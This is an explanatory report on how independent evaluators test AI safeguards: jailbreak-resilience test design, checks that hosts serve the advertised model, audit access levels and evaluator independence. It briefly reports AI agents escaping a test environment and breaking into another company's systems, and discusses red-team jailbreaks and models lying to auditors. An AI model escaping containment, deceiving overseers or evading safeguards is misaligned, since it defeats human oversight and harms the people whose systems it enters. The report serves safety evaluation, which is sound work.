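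South Korea and Singapore later compared results on safety itself. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Testing AI Agents for Data Leakage Risks in Realistic Tasks* (2026) describes 11 scenarios in which an AI agent had to do a routine job, such as handling a refund, without leaking sensitive data. Each institute ran every scenario ten times on three unnamed models. A run counted as fully safe only if the agent met every safety condition that applied.

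| Model | Fully safe runs, Singapore | Fully safe runs, Korea | Conditions met, Singapore | Conditions met, Korea |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 57% | 35% | 84% | 79% |
| B | 36% | 14% | 70% | 60% |
| C | 14% | 3% | 64% | 60% |

The models rank in the same order at both institutes by number of fully safe runs, but Model A's rate was 22 points higher in Singapore than in Korea. The institutes attribute the differences to how they set up the exercise and to the software around the agents. Their results are closer on the share of conditions met, because a single missed condition stops a run from counting as fully safe. However, Models B and C tie on that measure in Korea.

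Model C's figures are the hardest to interpret because an agent that fails to send an email has no chance to leak anything in it. In Korea, the model failed so many steps that 82% of the safety conditions never came into play, compared with 26% in Singapore.

*International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) is more useful for finding out which settings matter. In its cybersecurity part, the institutes tested two open-weight models on two sets of hacking puzzles, changing one setting at a time. Temperature had the clearest effect. Raising it from 0.55 to 1.15 cut one model's average score on the easier set by 39%. The other model was much less sensitive, possibly because its other settings already limited its choice of words. The paper's closing summary names the wrong model as the sensitive one. In a separate part of the exercise, Korea varied the temperature of a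 third model and found no significant effect.

Other changes mattered less. Doubling the token limit from 2.5 million to 5 million produced almost no extra successes. New instructions lowered success on the easier set by up to six points, but their effect was not significant in an analysis of all the results together. Removing one of the agents' tools also had no significant effect, because the agents usually worked around the loss.

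Faults in the test environment may have lowered the models' scores more. One puzzle gave the wrong name for a file, which caused four of ten attempts to fail. A keyword search found signs of technical faults, such as missing files and timeouts, in 13% of one model's failures and 40% of the other's. The models could still have solved those puzzles in other ways, so the faults don't explain every failure.

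Results also varied between attempts with the same settings. Each model solved about half of the easier puzzles on some attempts but not others. A team that reruns each attack once should therefore expect different results from the first team's on many individual attacks, even if the overall rates agree.

### Whether the public gets the tested model

A successful rerun shows that the attacks work on the model the second team tested, which may not be the one customers get. A company that hosts a model can save money by running a compressed version or sending some requests to a cheaper model.

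Outsiders can check for this if they have a copy of the original weights. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, send the same prompts to the hosted service and to their own copy, and count the positions at which two answers have the same token. They then calculate

D = (average match within the service's answers) + (average match within the copy's answers) − 2 × (average match between the two).

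If both sources run the same model, D should be close to zero. To see how large D could get by chance, the tester can shuffle the answers between the two groups many times and recalculate D each time. With 25 prompts and about ten answers to each, the test typically had a 77% chance of catching a change such as compression. Gao and colleagues applied it to 31 services that offered Llama models, at less than a dollar per check, and found that the answers from 11 of them differed from those produced by the weights Meta had released.

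A dishonest host can defeat this test by cheating only some of the time. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) found in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* that the test did no better than chance when a compressed version of the model wrote 20% of the answers. Asking the model to identify itself doesn't help much, because a host can tell it to give another name.

A newer test, *API-TAIL* (2026), looks for a few odd answers among many normal ones. It measures how surprising each answer would be if the advertised model had written it. Legitimate differences in settings tend to make all the answers more surprising or all of them less so, so the test adjusts for that shift and then counts the answers that still stand out. With 200 requests, it had at least a 69% chance of catching a 10% substitution in 13 of 16 comparisons. Adapted versions of two older tests, including the one from Gao and colleagues,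 caught none of the 10% substitutions they were tested on. One substitute for *API-TAIL* to detect was an earlier version of the advertised model, hosted by the model's own developer. The test caught a 10% substitution by that version 71% of the time with 400 requests, short answers and fixed settings, but almost never with longer answers and the host's default settings, which ordinary users get.

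Passing such a test doesn't prove honesty, because a pass applies only to the prompts the tester tried. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) makes this point after testing unofficial services that claim to offer well-known models.

Outsiders have no copy of the weights of closed models such as Claude and GPT to compare with, but they can still check whether a service has changed since the test. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) sent the letter "x" to 189 services every hour and recorded the probabilities each model gave to possible first tokens. Over more than four months they found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open-weight models. Two hosts replied to their questions but wouldn't give details. Checking a service every hour would cost about 14 cents a year, but only 23% of the services they could reach on one large marketplace reported these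 probabilities.

This method does not reliably show whether safeguards have changed. A developer could add or remove a separate filter for weapons questions without changing how the model responds to "x". A tester would have to keep sending harmful requests to notice the change.

### Whether testers get special treatment

A developer that knows which account belongs to a tester could switch on stronger filters for that account alone. In the invented ranking, Model B's developer could match Model A's score by blocking only six of 50 answers. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (2026) finds the same weakness in audits of whether a model treats groups of people equally, where changing a few answers can be enough to pass.

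Special treatment can also be open and well meant. In 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI relaxed some filters for each other's tests and said so, which let readers allow for the difference. Readers can't allow for a secret change, whether it relaxes or tightens the filters.

The obvious check is to send the same attacks from the tester's known account and from ordinary paid accounts, then compare the results. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) recommends making test prompts look like normal traffic, so that a host can't recognise them and send them to a better model. Jailbreaks are much harder to disguise than ordinary questions because filters are built to recognise them. The comparison also needs about 160 attempts per account to detect a gap like the one between Models A and B, and the developer might suspend the ordinary accounts before the test is finished.

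Deeper access would make cheating harder. According to *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026), a developer can easily change a final answer but would struggle to fake the many layers of internal calculations that led to it. The auditor still needs a good method for reading those calculations and enough samples to spot inconsistencies.

### Secure hardware and zero-knowledge proofs

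Some chips can prove which model they are running by using a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of the processor that protects the data and software inside it, even from the company operating the machine. The chip issues a signed statement that identifies the software and weights it has loaded. If the developer has published a hash of the model, a tester can check the statement against it, and a customer can later do the same. The sealed area could also hold both the weights and the attacks, so that the tester could run the attacks without revealing them to the developer or seeing the weights.

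Cai and colleagues measured how much the secure mode slows a small Llama model on a single Nvidia H100 chip. With one request at a time, the speed fell from 117 tokens a second to 99, or about 15%. With 64 requests at once, which is closer to how a commercial service works, it fell by less than 3%. The wait for the first token rose by 9% with one request and 16% with 64. Leading models run on many chips at once, so the slowdown could be different for them.

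The signed statement covers only what is inside the sealed area. If the developer's filters run elsewhere, the developer could change them and the statement would still match. Users also have to trust the chip's manufacturer, and the developer has to agree to the arrangement.

A zero-knowledge proof would remove the need to trust the manufacturer, because it lets anyone check that a particular model produced a particular answer without seeing the weights. However, these proofs are slow to produce. Chauvin and colleagues cite a system that takes several minutes to produce one for a model with 13 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. The first stage of FAR.AI's test involved 240,000 attempts (1,500 variants × 40 requests × 4 models). At an assumed five minutes each, proving every answer would take one machine more than two years. Chauvin and colleagues also mention a method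 based on a kind of hashing that needs much less computation, but it also requires the host's cooperation.

Neither technique would show that an answer was harmful or that the attacks were well chosen. Nvidia has built the secure mode into two generations of its chips, so a developer could already offer it. The evaluators described here used simpler methods. FAR.AI relied on redaction and a request form, and the national institutes compared code and logs.

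## How to design an independent test of resilience

Most of the faults described so far are easier to prevent when planning a test than to correct in its results. Suppose an insurer is pricing policies that cover two developers against claims that criminals misused their models. It wants to know whether Model A's safeguards are harder to break than Model B's, so it hires an evaluator with no stake in either company. The insurer and the evaluator would have to settle the following points, roughly in this order.

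### State the claim

The test should address a specific claim, such as that a skilled attacker needs longer to get working help with cyberattacks from Model A than from Model B when using the publicly released versions of both. "Model A is safer" is too vague to test. The insurer should also decide how large a difference in time, say threefold, would change its prices, because that determines how large the test must be.

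In July 2026, the national institutes in the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science published *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* for outside evaluators. It similarly advises them to define precisely what they are measuring, and what they are leaving out, before they choose a test. The guidance mostly covers what models can do and excludes safeguard tests and red teaming, so some of it needs adapting for resilience tests.

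The insurer can check its claim by inventing a few possible results and asking two colleagues whether each result would support the claim. If the colleagues disagree, the claim needs rewriting.

### Fix the attacker, the effort and the stopping rule

The insurer has in mind a criminal with professional hacking skills, an ordinary paid account and public tools, who might spend 20 hours on a model before trying something else. A state agency with months to work would probably break both models and a beginner might break neither, so testing against those attackers would reveal little about the difference between A and B.

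Each expert the evaluator hires attacks each model until they find a universal jailbreak for cyberattacks or have spent 20 hours on it. The evaluator should decide the number of experts in advance. If it instead checks the results at five equally spaced points and stops as soon as one model has a statistically significant lead, its chance of reporting a difference between two equally resilient models rises from 5% to about 14%.

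A flexible stopping rule can work if the evaluator writes it down before testing and bases it on precision rather than on which model is ahead. For example, UK AISI's open-source tool optstop keeps a test running where uncertainty is high and stops it where the estimates are precise or stable enough.

If nobody breaks either model in 20 hours, the limit was too short to compare them. The evaluator can then report only that each model takes more than 20 hours to break.

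### Why hours are a better measure than a single rate

Given enough time, a determined attacker's success rate approaches 100% against every model, but the time needed varies. Davies, who leads UK AISI's red team, said in December 2025 that some developers' latest models took about 30 minutes to break and others about five hours.

A simple model shows the same thing in numbers. If an attacker has the same chance of success in every hour, and success takes m hours on average, the chance of success within t hours is

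1 − e^(−t/m).

Suppose m is 30 hours for Model A and 10 for Model B. After 100 hours, the attacker has a 96% chance of having broken A and has almost certainly broken B. After two hours, the chances are 6% and 18%. Many attackers will have given up by then, or the developer may have suspended their accounts, so the early hours matter most for how much misuse the safeguards prevent.

The institute took about as long to develop jailbreaks in 2026 as it had in its longest 2025 efforts, which took about seven hours. According to The Decoder, it developed a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in six hours, and the jailbreak worked on every malicious cyber request that OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that the institute's cyber jailbreaks for the next model, often developed within hours, appeared to leave the model's hacking skills intact.

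These times don't form a trend, because the institute's methods have also improved. In February 2026, UK AISI introduced an automated attack that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. A model that lasts six hours against better attackers may be more resilient than one that lasted seven against worse ones. The testers also had help with GPT-5.6 that criminals wouldn't get. OpenAI showed them the exact wording of its policies, the reasoning of its safety monitor and immediate feedback from its filters. Someone with an ordinary account would probably need longer.

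Evaluators also have to count the attackers who fail. Suppose six experts attack a model for up to 20 hours each. Three succeed, after 4, 10 and 16 hours, and three give up at the limit. The average of the successes is 10 hours, but this ignores 60 hours of failed work. If the chance of success is constant, the better estimate is all the hours divided by the number of successes:

(4 + 10 + 16 + 20 + 20 + 20) / 3 = 30 hours.

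With only three successes, the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 10 to 145 hours, so six experts are too few to compare similar models. If none of the six had succeeded in their combined 120 hours, the test would have shown with 95% confidence that the average was at least 40 hours.

Davies calls time "a pretty rough metric". It depends on who is attacking, and it leaves out the cost of computing, which can be large. OpenAI's automated search for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6 used more than 700,000 hours of processor time. The combined cost of the experts' time and the computing is a fuller measure. But this is the cost of finding a jailbreak, and someone who copies it from a forum pays almost nothing, so a report should also state how long each jailbreak worked before the developer fixed it.

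### Register the plan and hold back requests

Before the evaluator gets access to the models, it should give a dated copy of its plan to someone outside the project. The plan should list the versions and settings, the number of experts, the judge, the calculations and the tables that will appear in the report. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends also getting draft reports of the results approved at this stage. These steps make it hard to choose a comparison because of how it turned out. Plans can change for good reasons, for example if a developer replaces a model halfway through, but the report should list each change and explain any comparison that appears only in the plan or only in the report.

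The evaluator also needs requests that nobody uses while preparing the attacks. Otherwise it may end up with an attack that suits the wording of those particular requests and does much worse on others. The guidance calls this kind of reuse one of the most common and consequential mistakes. It suggests dividing the items into three separate sets:

- two to five for first experiments
- 70–80% of the items for tuning
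- 20–30% for the final score

The insurer's evaluator would do better to reverse the last two proportions, because a larger final set gives a more precise result. The guidance allows this, since it calls the percentages a rule of thumb and says that the absolute size of each set usually matters more. If an attack does much better on the tuning requests than on the final ones, the evaluator has fitted it too closely to the tuning requests and should report only the final score.

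A public body could keep the final set. The US standards agency NIST began such a programme in July 2026, described in its *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE) Overview & Road Map* (2026). Outside organisations supply data that nobody else can see, developers volunteer their models, and NIST publishes the scores with their uncertainty. The programme started with three tests and results from one model. According to NIST's *FAQs*, the first tasks cover quantum dots (tiny semiconductor devices), genomics and events in videos, so none tests safeguards. NIST warns that a model's results on these tasks may not apply to other tasks.

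Safeguard tests would be harder to keep secret. If the filters run on the developer's servers, the developer receives every request the evaluator sends. The evaluator should assume that the final set is no longer secret after one use and write new requests for the next test.

### Use experts as well as software

Fixed attacks cost little to run, and the evaluator can send exactly the same ones to both models, but they reflect the models people attacked in the past. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a fixed test of attacks that programs had designed to break earlier OpenAI models, so those models naturally did worse on it than Astra did. As a sensible precaution, OpenAI got half the attacks from a program whose output it hadn't used in training.

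The same system card describes a second test, in which attackers change their strategy in response to the model's answers. OpenAI counts the model as successful at n attempts only if it gives no harmful help in any of them. This is closer to what the insurer wants to know, though these attackers were also OpenAI's own.

Automated searches can miss weaknesses that people find quickly. UK AISI found new universal jailbreaks in every round despite OpenAI's 700,000 hours of computing. The institute's experts also use software, however. The Indian Express' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* describes four of them using a program to send a chatbot thousands of prompts until it gave instructions for making anthrax. According to OpenAI, the team that tested its biological safeguards in 2025 combined red teamers with biosecurity specialists. The insurer's evaluator would need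 people who can tell whether hacking advice would work.

An open competition is another way to find skilled attackers. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* discusses Gray Swan's competition, in which participants attacked 13 models. They hijacked every model at least once, but the number of successful attacks differed sharply between models, and more capable models weren't always more secure. Competitions bring in more ideas than a small hired team could, but organisers have less control over how long each person spends on each model, so the hours spent attacking it are harder to measure.

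CAISI also found that attacks that worked on the more robust models were particularly likely to work on the weaker ones, but not the other way round. The competition tested hidden instructions that hijack agents, and other jailbreaks may not transfer the same way. If they do, an expert who first breaks the more robust model could break the weaker one in minutes with the same attack, while an expert who starts with the weaker model would have less of an advantage on the other. The evaluator should have half the experts start with each model and compare results from the first sessions separately from later ones. Afterwards it can try every successful attack on both models.

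If one person accounts for most of the successes, the result depends too much on that person's skill. If the experts find nothing that the fixed attacks missed, they may have lacked skill or time.

### Check the judge and count wrongful refusals

People outside the evaluator's team should label a sample of each model's answers without knowing which model wrote them. The evaluator can use these labels to correct the judge's errors on each model, and should do so before setting the pass mark for a universal jailbreak. A judge that misses successes makes the pass mark stricter than it looks, as FAR.AI's did. The evaluator should also keep all the models' answers and the judge's verdicts, as the network's guidance recommends, and look for signs that a model recognised the test. If the labellers often disagree, the definition of harmful help is probably unclear, and a better judge won't fix that.

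Reading an answer may not reveal whether it would help a criminal. For cyberattacks, the evaluator can have the jailbroken model attempt hacking exercises in a closed environment. OpenAI did this with the best universal jailbreak from its automated search. With blocking switched off, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 83.0% of the exercises under the jailbreak and 83.6% without it, so the jailbreak barely reduced its ability.

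The evaluator should also measure how often each model refuses harmless requests on the same subjects as the harmful ones, so that a model can't score well by refusing everything. If both models answer every harmless request, the requests were probably too easy to show where the safeguards are too strict.

SecureBio, an outside evaluator of biological risks, tested two OpenAI models this way with their safeguards on. According to OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But Astra allowed 95.3% of the harmless requests, down from 99% for Sol.

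Suppose these rates applied to 10,000 biology requests, of which 100 were harmful. Astra would stop 83 of the harmful requests and refuse about 465 harmless ones, while Sol would stop 66 and refuse 99. Astra would stop 17 more harmful requests but refuse about 366 more harmless ones, which may be worthwhile if the harmful requests are about pandemics but not if they are about minor offences. Everyday requests are probably easier to classify than the ones in the test, so the real number of wrongful refusals may be lower.

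### Retest after fixes and set an expiry date

Developers usually fix the weaknesses that testers report. The evaluator should then repeat the successful attacks to see whether the fixes work, and give experts more hours to find new attacks. The first check alone is too easy to pass. When OpenAI first tried its best automated jailbreak on GPT-5.6 Sol with blocking switched on, the model solved 10% of the hacking exercises, and after more fixes it solved none. Yet UK AISI kept finding other jailbreaks, and OpenAI says the institute expects further testing to find similar ones.

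Astra's tests had a similar result. OpenAI found that old cyber jailbreaks no longer produced working attacks, but when it searched for new techniques, it found more jailbreaks and worked to fix them. Four private red-teaming firms found none that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious jailbreak.

A retest should measure wrongful refusals again, since a developer can fix a jailbreak by blocking a whole subject. It must also test the system that customers will get. The Decoder reports that OpenAI updated GPT-5.5's safeguards several times after UK AISI broke them, but a configuration problem prevented the institute from checking the final version. The six-hour figure therefore applies to a system that OpenAI later changed, and nobody outside the company had confirmed that the changes worked.

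Brundage and colleagues note that changes to a system can make a conclusion misleading within days or weeks. They recommend that each finding state its assumptions and lapse automatically when one no longer holds. The insurer's report might expire after three months, or sooner if either developer changes its model or filters or if someone publishes a universal jailbreak. The evaluator could rerun a small sample of the fixed attacks every week to detect unannounced changes.

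### How much access to ask for

The insurer's claim is about the public versions of the models, so the evaluator can test it with ordinary accounts, which also make it harder for a developer to give the testers special treatment. More access would help the evaluator explain the result. Switching off the outer filters would show how much of Model A's lead comes from them. Experts find weaknesses faster when they get feedback from the filters and monitors, as UK AISI did. With further access, the evaluator could inspect the model's internal calculations for problems that its answers don't reveal, and check the developer's records to see whether the company follows its own rules.

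Brundage and colleagues define four assurance levels by how much an auditor can see and how much it must take on trust. They apply the levels to whole companies, but the table shows what an auditor could conclude about safeguards at each level.

| Level | Time and access | Possible conclusion about safeguards | What the auditor could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months; queries with filters on or off; the company's written statements | Standard tests found no basic failures in this system | Weaknesses that take more skill to find; any deliberate concealment |
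| 2, moderate | Months; some model internals, test logs, incident records and staff interviews | The company's own safeguard tests give the same results when repeated, and customers get the system that the auditor tested | Problems in areas the auditor didn't sample; sophisticated fraud |
| 3, high | Several years; full access to models and records, with continuous monitoring | The safeguards have stayed in place through every major change | Deception that also defeats the monitoring |
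| 4, very high | Continuous; hardware checks and unannounced inspections | The company isn't secretly running a copy without safeguards | Entirely new methods of evasion |

A higher audit level means more confidence in the conclusion, whatever the conclusion is. For example, a Level 3 audit could establish beyond reasonable doubt that a company's safeguards are poor. A Level 4 audit would not make a jailbreak less likely unless the developer acted on the auditor's findings.

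Brundage and colleagues recommend Level 1 as a minimum for all developers of frontier AI and Level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced. In January 2026, they thought only Level 1 was achievable immediately. They estimated, with great uncertainty, that a Level 1 audit would cost $300,000–$600,000 and a Level 2 audit $1 million or more. They estimated that the higher levels could cost several million dollars a year.

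Developers worry that outsiders with this much access could leak their secrets. Trusted execution environments could protect both sides, but Anthropic and UK AISI have tried them only on small systems that weren't in commercial use.

Actual access can fall far short of these levels. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* describes the only outside investigation into how OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices but couldn't query the main model involved.

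### What data and computing power can replace

If a developer refuses to reveal its model's internals, an evaluator might ask for more queries or more computing power instead. In a November 2026 paper, Goyal, Cen and Ho measured how well such substitutes work in three audit tasks. For each task, they trained a small program, called a probe, to do the auditor's job, and varied the probe's size, the amount of data it had and its access to the audited model. None of the three tasks measured resilience to jailbreaks.

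The first task was to estimate how differently a model treats two groups of people, using 1,650 small models built for the purpose. More data and larger probes helped most. With a reasonably large probe, extra queries reduced the average error by 0.04–0.10, while access to the model's internals reduced it by only 0.01–0.03. The gap between the groups is a difference between two averages of the model's answers, so an auditor can estimate it from the answers alone.

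In the second task, a dishonest developer sometimes gave the auditor the model's answer to a different question. Goyal, Cen and Ho measured detection as the chance that the probe would rate a random dishonest answer as more suspicious than a random honest one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. A probe with access only to final answers stayed at about 0.5 however much data it had. Adding access to the model's raw score raised the result by 0.08 on average, and adding access to its internal layers raised it by about 0.11 more. With this access, more data also helped, but only up to about 100 queries per model.

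The third task was to recognise lies told by four open-weight language models. On the same scale, a probe given 3,000 labelled conversations but no access to the models' internals scored 0.90. A probe given only 100 conversations and access to one internal layer scored 0.92, and one given all 3,000 conversations and that access scored 0.98. Adding more layers improved the score by almost nothing, and making the probe 25 times larger improved it by at most 0.035.

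The probes' average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67 on kinds of lies they hadn't been trained on, even with full access, and more training data often lowered it slightly. If an evaluator builds a detector from known jailbreaks, it could also do worse on new ones.

The right exchange therefore depends on the task. Measuring jailbreak resilience may be more like the first task, because a successful jailbreak is visible in the answer. Extra attempts and expert hours might then be worth more than seeing the model's internals. Checking whether a developer is giving testers special treatment is closer to the second task. Nobody should write either guess into a contract or a law until someone has run the same kind of experiment on jailbreaks.

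### A budget for comparing two models

The insurer's evaluator plans two main measurements. First, it will measure how often the strongest known attack on each model works, with one try per request. The evaluator writes 535 harmful requests: 5 for first experiments, 100 for tuning and 430 for the final score. By the usual sample-size formula, 430 requests give an 80% chance of detecting a difference between true rates of 5% and 10%. It also writes 430 harmless requests, which are more than enough to detect a gap in wrongful refusals as large as the one between Astra and Sol.

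The second measurement is how long experts take to break each model. Twenty experts attack each model for up to 20 hours, which takes at most 20 × 2 × 20 = 800 hours. If the true average time to break a model is 30 hours for Model A and 10 for Model B, about 10 experts should break A within the limit and 17 should break B. The test would have a 78% chance of detecting the difference, and the experts would probably need about 465 of the 800 hours.

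The table assumes that experts make 30 attempts an hour and that they claim 40 universal jailbreaks, of which 27 prove genuine.

| Part of the test | Attempts | Expert hours | Answers labelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write and check 965 requests, at 20 minutes each | – | 320 | – |
| Try 30 known attacks on the 100 tuning requests, on both models | 6,000 | – | – |
| Send the final requests with the best attack and without one, and the harmless requests | 2,580 | – | – |
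| Timed attacks by 20 experts | 24,000 | 800 | – |
| Try each claimed jailbreak on 50 of the final requests, on both models | 4,000 | – | – |
| Label 400 answers per model, with two readers for each answer | – | 80 | 800 |
| Retest after fixes: repeat 27 jailbreaks and give five experts 20 hours on each model | 7,350 | 200 | – |
| Design, software, analysis and report | – | 400 | – |
| Total | 43,930 | 1,800 | 800 |

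Assuming every kind of expert costs $150 an hour and each attempt costs 10 cents, the experts would cost $270,000 and the attempts about $4,400. The total is slightly below the range that Brundage and colleagues give for a Level 1 audit, which would examine one company more broadly. Doubling the hourly rate to $300 would raise the total to about $544,000, while doubling the price of an attempt would add only about $4,400.

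Using ten experts instead of twenty would save the insurer up to $60,000 but reduce the chance of detecting a threefold difference in time to about 49%. Dropping the retest would save about $31,000 but leave the insurer with figures for safeguards that the developers may already have replaced. If money is short, the insurer would do better to drop the comparison and test only whether Model B lasts at least five hours on average. If ten experts each spent two hours on it without finding a universal jailbreak, the insurer could make that claim with 95% confidence, provided that the chance of success doesn't rise as the experts learn more about the model.

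## Who chooses, pays and edits the evaluator

Even a well-designed test can mislead if the developer chooses the evaluator, pays for the work, limits what the evaluator sees and edits the report. In September 2026, evaluators published an open letter setting out their minimum conditions: independent control of findings, broad access to AI companies and protection from retaliation. Reuters reports that more than 200 researchers have signed it, including AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton.

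Developers also made promises in response to OpenAI's agents breaking into Hugging Face's systems in July. Anthropic's Dario Amodei said that outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised them "employee-like access", but the terms that followed were narrower than either promise.

### Selection

Letting a developer choose its evaluator can bias a result even if every evaluator is honest. Suppose five firms could test a model whose true attack success rate is 10%. Their methods differ, so their results vary around 10% with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points. A developer that knows the firms' habits and hires the most lenient one will get a result of about 6.5% on average. Assigning the firm at random would give an average of 10%.

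Anthropic chose Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator, one whose staff work inside the developer. When Anthropic announced this in September, it was still working out what Faculty could see and how it would report. Accenture and Anthropic had announced a partnership in December 2025 to bring Claude to business customers, so Faculty's owner has a commercial interest in Claude's reputation.

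On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors. Apollo Research and METR both study whether AI systems could escape human control, Transluce develops ways to examine how models behave, and Goodfire studies models' internal workings. The blogger thezvi quotes the announcements at length in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* and gives the terms of the agreements.

| Assessor | What it will examine | Length | An important limit |
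|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against OpenAI's intentions, and whether OpenAI would notice | Four months, with six people | It can't publish what employees say without confirmation |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training by reward) | Not given | The scope is narrower than METR had proposed |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks, with about eight more planned for early 2027 | It can't publish results about models used only inside OpenAI |
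| Goodfire | Models' internal workings during training | Not given | Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers |

OpenAI says these first assessments focus on alignment and on safeguards during training and internal use. They may reveal much about those subjects, but buyers can't use them to judge how well the public versions resist jailbreaks. thezvi points out that none of the four will check whether OpenAI keeps its safety commitments.

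The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, describes three jobs for outside assessors: checking a developer's own tests, applying different tests, and supplying expertise the developer lacks. Goodfire's work mostly fits the third, since OpenAI's staff will use its findings to improve their models. Transluce will mainly check OpenAI's tests. A reader who sees only that a developer "worked with independent assessors" can't tell which of these jobs the assessors did.

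Developers have a practical reason to choose their own assessors. The forum says few organisations can do this work rigorously and securely, and that technical standards for it don't yet exist. With so few candidates, a random draw might pick a firm that lacks the right skills or already works for a competitor.

### Payment

OpenAI says in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) that it never makes payment depend on an assessment's results. This rules out the most direct financial pressure, but an evaluator that hopes for another contract still has a reason to please OpenAI.

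METR takes no payment for its risk assessments, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, but it accepts access to the models and free use of them. It estimates that it used about $400,000 of free OpenAI credits while investigating the Hugging Face attack.

The best evidence on what happens when companies choose and pay their auditors comes from pollution control. In the Indian state of Gujarat, the regulator required certain factories to hire private auditors to measure their emissions. Duflo and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, ran a two-year experiment with 473 plants. About half kept the usual system. For the others, the researchers and the regulator made several changes together:

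- They assigned auditors to plants at random.
- They paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central pool.
- They sent other technicians to repeat a random sample of the measurements, which the study calls back-checks.
- In the second year, they paid auditors more for accurate readings.

Under the usual system, auditors reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles in the air. Back-checks put the true share at 59%. Many of the false readings were just below the limit. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. The plants they audited also cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations.

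Some auditors worked under both systems at once and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement didn't depend on finding more honest people. But the experiment can't show how much each change contributed, because the plants received all the changes together.

Back-checks could be a useful deterrent in AI testing too. If a public body repeats a random fifth of an evaluator's tests, an evaluator that shades ten results has about an 89% chance (1 − 0.8^10) of having at least one checked. Detecting the shading would be harder than in Gujarat, where a technician can measure a chimney again a few days later and compare the reading with a legal limit. An AI developer may have patched its model by then, and no law sets a maximum attack success rate.

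Gujarat also had many plants and auditors, which made random assignment practical, and a regulator that could punish polluters. Frontier AI has few developers and few qualified evaluators. The experiment is good evidence that a client's control over its auditor can badly distort results, but the size of the improvement may not carry over to AI.

### A pooled fund

Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, propose a common fund similar to Gujarat's central pool. Large AI companies would pay into the fund, which would select and pay the assessors. Each company might contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, which Koivula and Tlaie estimate at roughly $10–50 million at 2025 levels. Even $10 million would cover several of the Level 2 audits that Brundage and colleagues priced at $1 million or more.

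The Frontier Model Forum would provide the initial funding, but an independent nonprofit would run the fund with advice from industry and civil society. The nonprofit would set minimum qualifications for assessors and rotate those that work with a single developer. Assessors would have a protected way to report interference, and companies that retaliated would face sanctions.

Because the fund would pay evaluators, a developer could no longer punish one by withholding its fee. If contributions were voluntary, developers could still leave the fund, and several might do so after a run of embarrassing reports. A legal duty to contribute would make the funding more secure. The fund would also need an agreement on access, because developers could still refuse it.

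Koivula and Tlaie also warn about assessors who own shares in an AI company or later take a job there. Central payment wouldn't remove those conflicts. California's new law on AI auditors deals with part of the problem. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), an auditor may not seek or accept a job with a client during the audit. An earlier version of the bill would also have banned taking such a job for 12 months afterwards, but the final version dropped this.

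### Access

Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) write in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that outside evaluators often get limited access, information and time, which makes their conclusions less reliable. OpenAI's embedded assessors will see much more than an ordinary customer. OpenAI's list of what they may receive, depending on the assessment, includes source code, training data, monitoring systems and unfinished versions of models, as quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

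Critics object that OpenAI's embedded assessors don't have the access an employee has. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's Slack messages. She said employees help an evaluator find its blind spots. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors. It also said that assessors can ask to speak to people it hasn't approved in advance.

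Apollo has published the most detailed terms. OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo may interview, though Apollo can suggest names. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that OpenAI may withhold information for technical, security or intellectual property reasons, but not just because it is unfavourable. The rule is sensible, but Apollo may struggle to enforce it, because an outsider who hasn't seen a document can't easily tell why the company withheld it.

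Apollo can publish something it learned from an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits Apollo's conclusions. These rules protect OpenAI from rumours but still let Apollo warn readers.

Mother Jones criticises the four agreements for giving assessors very different amounts of time and access, and argues that a truly independent investigation wouldn't let OpenAI decide so much. The magazine discloses that its parent company is suing OpenAI over copyright. Readers can easily confirm the unequal terms from the announcements.

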